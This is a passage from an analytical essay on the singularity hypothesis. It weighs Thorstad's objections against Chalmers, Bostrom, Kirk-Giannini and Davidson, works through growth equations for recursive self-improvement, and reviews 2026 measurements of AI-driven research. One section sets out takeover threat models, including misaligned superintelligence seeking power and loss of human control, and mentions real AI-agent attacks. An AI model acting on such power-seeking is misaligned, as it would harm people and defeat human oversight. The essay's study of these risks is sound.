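Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a world war or an energy shortage, or motives. People may not want AI+, governments may ban it, and AI+ systems may decline to build successors because it is not in their interest. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the government would not try one because a rival might then build AI+ first, the reason Vinge gave. Chalmers also points out that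 the order of events could matter. If the first AI+ greatly valued making better successors, an explosion might be inevitable, but a later AI+ with the same values might find other AI+ systems in its way.

### Bostrom's faster version

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a much quicker explosion. Bostrom divides the design effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the effort needed for each unit of improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

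rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance is constant and effort rises in step with the system's intelligence, intelligence grows only exponentially. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which produces a finite-time singularity. In his model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that chip makers kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and capital. Economists estimate that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

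### How much growth a singularity needs

Thorstad thinks people underestimate how much growth the hypothesis requires. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. The hypothesis also requires growth to keep accelerating throughout. He considers this so unlikely at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

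World population shows how such forecasts can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a famous model published in 1960, it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, questioned whether the claim is so extraordinary. Some economists find that the world economy's growth has been accelerating for most of history, so a forecast that this pattern will roughly continue need not start with a very low probability. But population growth partly drove the pattern, and it has slowed. AI might make up for this by supplying workers much faster than families do. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, though it assumes much of what Chalmers and Bostrom need to establish.

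### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than forty US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to have the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

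Harder problems slow progress only if the amount of research doesn't rise fast enough to compensate. For decades, chip makers compensated by spending more, and AI could do so automatically, because a better system is also a better or cheaper researcher. If each doubling of AI ability takes 50% more work than the last but also doubles the amount of research done per month, each doubling takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up even though every step is harder. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work, it takes 3/2 = 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

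The same commenter on *Summary* made this point without the numbers, and Thorstad acknowledges in his paper that some defenders already build falling research productivity into their models. His examples of drugs and crops show that ideas get harder to find, but not how fast this happens in AI or how fast the supply of artificial researchers would grow.

### Bottlenecks

A process with many steps can be no faster than its slowest step allows. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink but the other tenth can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. With s as the speed-up of the nine-tenths, the overall speed-up is

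1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s),

which gets closer to 10 as s grows but never reaches it. Thorstad expects AI development to have many such steps. After decades of study, search algorithms may have little room left for improvement. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

The formula sets a ceiling on how much AI research can speed up, and the height of that ceiling matters a great deal. Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, which is true if an explosion has to keep accelerating. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one, which would shock everyone outside the laboratory. The objection is stronger when the bottleneck affects a large part of the work. If half of the work can't go any faster, AI research as a whole can at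 most double its speed, however clever the machines become. The slow part may be considerable, because training a large model takes months and researchers often need a lot of computing power just to find out whether an idea works.

### Physical limits

Thorstad's main example of a physical limit also comes from Moore's law. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same space takes more energy and can overheat the chip, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any other way of improving AI to have its own limits.

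*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, suggests that AI systems could become much more capable despite limits on chips, by finding better software for the chips that already exist. Experiments would still need computing power, but an explosion wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thinks that known sources of energy would last for many generations of AI+. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, less than many light bulbs use, so nothing suggests that physics sets the ceiling at the human level. Money has not run out yet either. According to the podcast Into AI Safety, private investment in AI was about $150 billion in 2024, and large technology companies were expected to spend almost twice as much on AI infrastructure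 the following year. As with Kurzweil and Modis, both sides expect growth to stop somewhere, but neither has good evidence about where.

### Hardware and intelligence

The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, or 25 doublings. Thorstad asks whether anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If not, intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

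Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because players measure their strength on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially, and both descriptions are correct. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asks for a scale that matches ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements don't extend far above the human level.

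Thorstad is right to ask defenders which measure of intelligence they mean, and why a higher score on it would bring a greater ability to design AI. It may be easier to avoid the question by counting intellectual labour instead, as the commenter on *Summary* suggested. If AI systems did a thousand times as much useful thinking as all human researchers, the practical effects could be enormous even if no single system was a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Thorstad's comparison with transistors doesn't count against this version of the hypothesis.

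His objections do give reason to think the strong reading is less likely to come true soon. Thorstad applies this to a decision some people already face, whether to pay a company to preserve their brain in the hope that a later civilisation will revive them on a computer. Preservation costs money, and the company may go out of business before the technology arrives. Some enthusiasts even consider preservation while still alive, although freezing or scanning the brain would kill them. A person who expects a singularity in twenty years might accept such risks, but the case for preservation is much weaker if the wait is likely to be centuries.

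### The weak hypothesis

When Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced *Rebooting the Singularity* in July, he wrote that philosophers had underestimated the good arguments for the singularity hypothesis and overestimated those against it. The weak hypothesis he and Davidson defend requires less than Thorstad's version, only a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They find this hypothesis easier to support, but they also defend the strong one, with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

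Thorstad discussed the label as a guest on Into AI Safety in October 2025. Without naming a paper, he described the weak hypothesis as the claim that AI will keep improving until it reaches general intelligence, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to the point where it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the best human. If this accurately describes Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's version, several of his own objections are much weaker against it.

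A claim about a limited period of fast progress needs less evidence than a claim about growth with no visible end. Physical limits also matter less, unless they are very close to present systems. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He worries about a decline that builds up over many cycles, and the weak hypothesis needs fewer cycles. It also doesn't require intelligence to keep pace with transistors over 25 doublings.

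Bottlenecks are harder for the weak hypothesis to answer, because a shortage of chips or slow experiments could hold AI research back from the first month, before any surge. The weak hypothesis still predicts rapid progress, so its defenders can accept a limited speed-up but not a trivial one, and they have to show that AI can speed up a large share of the research fairly soon.

Thorstad doesn't accept the weak hypothesis as a reply to his objections. He called it an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and accused people who use the label of trying to back out of their earlier claims. He argued that until recently everyone agreed that a singularity meant accelerating growth leading to a break in history.

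Thorstad has a point about Good, Vinge and Bostrom, who expected machines to leave people far behind. But the agreement was never as complete as he suggests. Chalmers's argument needs only a constant ratio between one generation and the next, which doesn't by itself require the growth rate to rise, and Thorstad's own paper lists him among those who use exponential growth. Defenders of the weak hypothesis should concede that it can't support the strong one's forecasts, such as uploaded minds by 2045. The weak hypothesis could still be true, and what it describes could still be dangerous, even if it is called something else.

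The forum discussion of *Summary* shows the disagreement behind this dispute over words. One commenter asked why growth had to be sustained at all, when a few days of an intelligence explosion might be enough. A reply, apparently from Thorstad, compared short-lived acceleration to population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The commenter answered that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future. On this view, machines need only be somewhat more capable than people and hard to stop, not thousands of times more intelligent.

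*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. It rejects the most extreme take-off scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI models' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Would a smaller surge be nearly as dangerous?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's most important claim for policy is that the weak hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. To test this claim, one can start with the argument for catastrophe that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In that argument, superintelligence emerges within days or months, so a single project gets too far ahead for anyone to resist. The superintelligence's goals need not match human goals, and almost any goal gives it a reason to seek power. The result may be extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

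A slower or smaller surge weakens this argument. Thorstad notes that rivals would have more time to catch up, and people more time to learn about the systems and react. How much this helps depends on how much warning people get and how long they need to respond. Suppose that a system that could do catastrophic harm arrives one month after the first clear sign of rapid self-improvement under the strong hypothesis, and one year after it under the weak one. If people need three years to notice the sign, agree on an adequate response and carry it out, both warnings are too short and the weak hypothesis is about as dangerous in this respect. If they need six months, they have time to act under the weak hypothesis but not under the strong one.

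Some responses take much longer than others. A company can stop a training run on the day it finds a problem. The European Union took more than three years to turn the first draft of its AI Act into law, and nobody knows how long it would take to find a reliable way to control machines more capable than their makers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's claim is therefore plausible if safety requires new laws, international agreements or difficult research, but much less plausible if the developers can see the danger themselves and switch the system off.

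The warning may also come late. If a company uses its newest systems internally before anyone else can examine them, most of a year-long surge could pass before governments knew about it. But AI could shorten the time needed to respond, because the systems that speed up AI research might also speed up safety research and help people monitor other systems. That would favour the weak hypothesis over the strong one, since people would have a chance to use the new tools and check the results before the next generation arrived.

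A system must also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks arguments that don't assume superintelligence often overlook this. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, relies on ordinary abilities such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that causing a financial disaster or misfiring a weapon would not destroy humanity, and that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of doing so. Real attacks by AI agents, such as the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, show that serious harm doesn't require superintelligence, but they came nowhere near causing human extinction.

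*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) mentions a partial answer to this objection. Several researchers treat the case for catastrophic risk as a set of separate paths rather than a single story in which every step has to come true, and some of these paths may not involve an intelligence explosion. Doubting the path that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe would then weaken only part of the case. Defenders of each remaining path would still have to show, in the detail Thorstad demands, that it leads to catastrophe.

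How worrying the weak hypothesis is also depends on what "AI safety" covers. Thorstad complained on Into AI Safety that people concerned about extinction had captured the term, making it harder to get money and attention for other dangers, such as military uses of AI or the mass theft of information by foreign governments. If safety includes those dangers, a few years of rapid progress could be nearly as bad as an explosion, because the systems would spread before anyone had learned to manage them. If safety means only human survival, the weak hypothesis is clearly less worrying, and defending the word "nearly" requires an argument about power as well as one about speed.

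The resources for a response are also small compared with the growth they would have to match. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, estimated that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024. Private investment in AI that year was more than 800 times as large. More money could shorten the response time, but it would not make governments willing to act. If officials everywhere reason as the cadets and staff at West Point did, each government will expect a rival to carry on, and even with a year of warning, there may be no government willing to stop.

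## The growth condition: when self-improvement explodes and when it only speeds things up

Whether self-improvement explodes depends on how much each gain helps produce the next. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the dividing line in a 1999 email exchange, and the dialogue between More and Kurzweil includes their equations. In these equations, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys.

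### The dividing line

Kurzweil first assumed that V rises in proportion to W, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. Without the constants, this gives

V = W and dW/dt = V, so dW/dt = W.

Here dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows. Doubling the knowledge doubles this speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

Moravec thought this was too pessimistic, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. Suppose that a better algorithm halves the work, a better chip design gets twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the power. On this assumption V grows exponentially with W:

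V = e^W, so dW/dt = e^W.

The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero. With t in years, V is 0.1 at ten years before zero, 1 at one year before and 12 at one month before, and it becomes infinite at zero.

The two men agreed that the truth lay somewhere in between, since new knowledge also makes some old knowledge obsolete. Moravec weakened his assumption step by step to see when the infinity would disappear, and it survived in a region where he had expected tame growth. One equation covers most of that region:

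dW/dt = W^p.

If W starts at 1, there are three cases.

- If p is below 1, W keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If p is exactly 1, W = e^t, which is exponential growth and never reaches infinity.
- If p is above 1, W = [1 − (p − 1)t]^(−1/(p − 1)), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1).

The solution becomes infinite at t = 1 when p = 2, at t = 10 when p = 1.1, and at t = 100 when p = 1.01. An exponent barely above 1 is enough for a finite-time singularity, but the singularity may be so far off that something else stops the process first.

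The exact boundary is even closer to Kurzweil's assumption than these powers suggest. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reports two cases that Moravec worked out. If dW/dt = W(1 + log W), W grows very fast but is finite at every date. If dW/dt = W(1 + (log W)²), W reaches infinity in finite time, even though the square of a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of W.

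Kurzweil also allowed for the money that people spend on computing, N, which he assumed grows exponentially on its own schedule. Knowledge then grows in proportion to N times V, or

dW/dt = e^(kt) × W, which gives W = exp((e^(kt) − 1)/k).

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. But the formula Kurzweil printed under that name raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t, which simplifies to a single exponent in t². That would be correct if spending grew by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage. Sandberg's review repeats the t² version. The slip doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, which he took from a separate formula, a true double exponential fitted to twentieth-century computers. Both the double exponential and the t² version stay finite at any given time.

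The result changes if knowledge also determines how much people spend. If N rises in proportion to W, total computing power is W², and the equation that Kurzweil gives is

dW/dt = W² + 1, so W = tan t,

which reaches infinity at t = π/2. The only difference is that better computers now attract more money. Sandberg sees no obvious reason to leave this feedback out. Kurzweil preferred to, and in a later discussion he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

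Some economists have accepted only growth equations that never produce infinite knowledge. Sandberg objects that an equation can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the end. The standard theories of gravity also produce infinities, and physicists take these as a sign of where the theories stop applying. An infinite result means that some limit outside the equation will take over, so it doesn't count against p being above 1. The equation can't be used to work out how high that limit is.

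Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn the dividing line into a general theorem about capability, I. If dI/dt is always at least a × I^p, with p above 1, then capability reaches infinity no later than

T = I(0)^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1)).

If growth is at most proportional to I, with a bounded constant, I cannot become infinite in finite time. The paper adds that limits on electricity, cooling and memory bandwidth can rule out this outcome in any real data centre, and it proposes estimating p from records of how AI systems improve.

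Such an estimate depends on the scale of measurement, as with chess ratings. A quantity that grows exponentially has p = 1, but its logarithm grows linearly and has p = 0.

### Kendiukhov's twelve years

Kendiukhov gives a worked example with p = 2. He calls the level of AI A and the intelligence of the engineers who design it I. While people do the engineering,

dA/dt = kIA,

and since human intelligence doesn't change, AI grows exponentially. He uses processor performance as the measure of AI, with a doubling time of 18 months, and assumes that the human brain is 100 times as powerful as the best machine. The continuous growth rate is then 0.462 a year, and machines reach parity after

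ln 100 / 0.462 ≈ 10 years.

From then on the machines do the engineering, so A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = kA².

The growth rate is no higher at the moment of the switch, but every gain now raises it. The first doubling after parity takes about 13 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth therefore becomes infinite 1/0.462 ≈ 2.2 years after parity, or about twelve years after the start.

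Kendiukhov says that these numbers only illustrate how the model works. The figure of 100 comes from dividing a median estimate of the brain's processing speed, 10^19 operations a second, by a supercomputer's 10^17. But published estimates for the brain run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. By the lowest estimate, the supercomputer had already far surpassed the brain, though it was not designing its successors. Computers would take about forty years to reach the highest. Kendiukhov is right that each tenfold error shifts the date by only five years, as with Kurzweil's similar estimates, but this assumes that processor performance measures intelligence.

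The exponent matters more than the starting figure. Kendiukhov also gives the solution for other powers of A. If growth at parity is equally fast but the exponent is 1.2 instead of 2, the final stage takes 11 years, and with 1.1 it takes 22. If the engineers' intelligence affects the growth rate only logarithmically, A never reaches infinity. We can't determine from past growth which version is right, because while people do the engineering, we can fit any of them by choosing k. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that speeds up before parity, as machines take over parts of the work.

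In an earlier model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg describes, the date also depends on spending. People buy machines that join the community of computer scientists, and a larger community improves hardware faster. At three levels of spending, each a tenth of the one before, the model reaches infinity after about 4½, 11 and 21 years, so cutting spending to a hundredth delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

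All these dates depend on assumptions about how machines would behave as engineers. Roodman (2026) instead fitted a growth model with random fluctuations to long-run estimates of world output. In the fitted model, an explosion is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman adds that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, but that growth over the last two centuries looks much steadier. Extrapolating the very old pattern of acceleration can't show whether AI will restore it after a long period of fairly constant growth in rich economies.

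### Five doublings on either side of the line

Under the equation for W, each doubling of W multiplies its growth rate by 2^(p − 1), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.87 times as long as the last when p = 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long when p = 0.8.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, five doublings take

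1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + 0.87³ + 0.87⁴ ≈ 3.9 years,

and infinitely many take 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years. If each takes 1.15 times as long, five doublings take 6.7 years and infinity never arrives.

| Total gain | Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long | Every doubling takes a year | Each doubling takes 1.15 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
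| 1,024-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About a million-fold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 102 years |
| Infinite | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

A 32-fold gain is therefore possible whether or not growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, and the slower route takes less than three years longer. Someone who worries about machines 32 times as capable as today's has little reason to care which kind of growth produces them. The difference in time becomes very large for a million-fold gain, which is closer to what Kurzweil expects by the middle of the century.

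It would also be hard to tell early on whether self-improvement was going to explode or only speed things up. The second doubling takes about ten months in the first case and fourteen in the second, a difference that measurement error could easily hide.

### Returns to research effort

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson support their strong hypothesis with a model from a family that economists call semi-endogenous growth. In its usual form,

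dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort. λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the exponent on A is below 1 and progress slows, as Thorstad expects.

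AI can change this by supplying the researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case in which machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that R is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β),

which has the same form as dW/dt = W^p. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if λ is greater than β, or r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. Over a long period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, for example, r is 2.

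Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also use γ, which describes how the number of AI researchers rises with effective compute, meaning the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. With fixed hardware, R is proportional to A^γ, and the condition becomes

γ × r > 1.

Their default is γ = 1, so that twice the effective compute means twice as many researchers.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson took their estimates of r from a 2024 study of several areas of software by Ege Erdil and colleagues. A reader who checked the estimates against the study found that they gave 1.51 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within fixed constraints, whereas the study's main model had a median of 1.077. Kirk-Giannini answered that he had meant to use the study's simpler "naive" estimates because he was suspicious of the complicated model, but he accepted two corrections. One figure,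 1.58, had come from the complicated model by mistake and should have been 1.66, and a 90% interval printed as 0.082 to 2.42 should have started at 0.82.

If λ and γ are both 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity in about 4.8 years with the r estimate of 1.51, but in about 21 years with the estimate of 1.077. The corrected interval includes values on both sides of 1. Forethought reached a more confident conclusion from several areas of machine learning and computer science, where software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But it measured research effort by the number of researchers. If access to more computing power also drove the progress, this method attributes too much of it to researchers and overestimates r.

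The same reader objected to setting γ at 1. Giving a chatbot twice as much time to think doesn't make its answers twice as good, and in OpenAI's own results, each equal step in accuracy requires several times as much computing. Copies of one AI are also identical, so they don't add the different training and ideas that each new human researcher brings.

Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on separate tasks, so accuracy on one task was the wrong comparison. He imagined a talented researcher, Ava, and asked whether a laboratory would get more from many copies of her or from hiring the same number of new people. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. New recruits would come from a limited pool, and their average quality would fall as the laboratory hired more of them. He concluded that γ was about 1.

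The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would probably increase output in proportion, but thought a company made up entirely of Avas would have her blind spots and nobody to point them out. Science depends on disagreement, and five copies of a chatbot don't produce ideas five times as good.

Kirk-Giannini's argument is stronger for a few copies than for the thousands that an explosion would involve. How much the dispute matters depends on r. If r is 1.51, γ needs to be above 0.66, so each doubling of effective compute must yield at least 1.58 times as much research effort. If r is 1.077, each doubling must yield at least 1.9 times as much, and even mild groupthink among the Avas would put the model below the threshold for an explosion.

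### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and testing uses chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Their model combines two inputs, computing power for research and the labour of people and machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

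Suppose computing power and labour count equally and the stock of chips is fixed. With σ = 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort only 1.8 times, and no amount of labour can more than double it. With σ = 2, ten times as much labour raises research effort 4.3 times, and adding more labour can raise it without limit.

When σ is above 1, an explosion occurs under the usual condition, that λ is greater than β. When σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and adding researchers stops helping. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could have set off such an explosion without AI.

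The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by shifting heavily towards computing, computing and researchers are probably substitutes. This comparison gave σ = 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

A second version of the model accounts for the growing size of AI systems. An idea that works in a small system may fail in a large one, so laboratories need experiments near the scale of their best systems, and these become more expensive as the systems grow. Counting these experiments instead of raw computing power gave an estimate of σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

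The two estimates give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant over time, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. It comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but according to another estimate for the same company and year, 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. This large gap may be partly due to different definitions of research.

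The bottleneck could also shift as AI learns to do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes progress that makes AI labour cheaper from progress that lets AI do tasks only people could do before. Its model treats research tasks as complements. If research moves at the pace of its slowest task, reducing the human share from a tenth to a hundredth raises the ceiling on the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. So a laboratory stuck at one ceiling may get past it with a more capable AI, but not just by running more copies of the old one. The paper's model leaves out experiments, however, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement over σ.

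### Measurements from 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected some of the recent values downwards in March, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months, which is still shorter than the long-run average.

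An exponent above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but the observed drop has other possible causes. AI companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people, so the speed-up doesn't show that AI was improving itself. The doubling time may also have fallen once and then settled at a new level. More measurements would help to decide, but in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

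Anthropic has measured its own research more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude, its AI system, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify who had led it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month as the post, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

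The two findings are compatible. If Claude took over 26% of the work, did it instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole process would be 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, so the real effect could be larger, but the index measures who leads the work, not how quickly it gets done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. The company says it has not reached this point and that doing so is not inevitable.

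Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrary to Good, that even full automation would not guarantee an explosion. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), attribute a lot of confusion to people using "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. The paper therefore studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of people, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stay the same. This happens when p is above 1, and it can be temporary because p may change as AI improves.

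For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three quantities must exceed 1.

1. The returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so the returns are about 1.
2. The effect of AI capability on research effort, which they treat as the unknown.
3. The effect of software efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The value is about 6.5.

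The unknown must therefore be at least 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

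This is the best available estimate, but its inputs are uncertain enough to reverse the answer. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still triple, the returns to research rise to ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. Research inputs may also be underestimated, which would have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are more than tripling each year while efficiency only triples, the returns are lower and the threshold is above 15%.

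The figure of 9% is no more certain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported a roughly fourfold gain. Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures all suggest gains, but people can misjudge their own productivity, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a controlled trial. They also ask companies to publish how much they spend on running AI models for research, for which almost no data exist.

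The calculation also holds the supply of chips fixed. In practice, better AI earns money, which buys more chips, much as better computers attract more spending in the tan t equation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson and Halperin, includes this economic loop. In its simple simulation, machines take over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The simulation begins with more automation than any company has reached, so it doesn't contradict the finding about the present. Davidson and Halperin say bottlenecks don't change the result if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.

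Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because agents repeat more of one another's work as laboratories add agents and computing power. It still expects AI to become central to AI development and to cause destabilising social change within a few years. In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model, these growing losses would mean that γ falls as the number of copies rises, so a model with a constant γ would overestimate how long the acceleration lasts.

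### What would accelerate

Even if software research passed the threshold for explosive growth, progress in other areas might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and much of programming. Companies could therefore keep getting better at making models efficient, while the models improved much more slowly at work where good data are scarce or success is hard to measure.

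The acceleration could also run out within AI research itself, if AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model. Some methods are already near their limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows when the remaining work is the kind AI doesn't help with.

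A spurt could still bring the 32-fold gain in the table, along with many of the dangers that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson attribute to the weak hypothesis. Kurzweil's hopes will be met only if the gains spread much further, even to the slow work of testing treatments for ageing.

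## Three accounts of a limited transformation: Amodei, Altman, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Faster AI research doesn't by itself cure diseases or raise wages. Three widely read essays discuss how advances in AI might reach everyday life, and none of them predicts an overnight transformation. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* two months later. Amodei and Altman sell the technology they write about, so they have an interest in how investors, governments and the public see its future.

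### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might arrive as early as 2026. The essay is about the five to ten years after that, assuming everything goes right.

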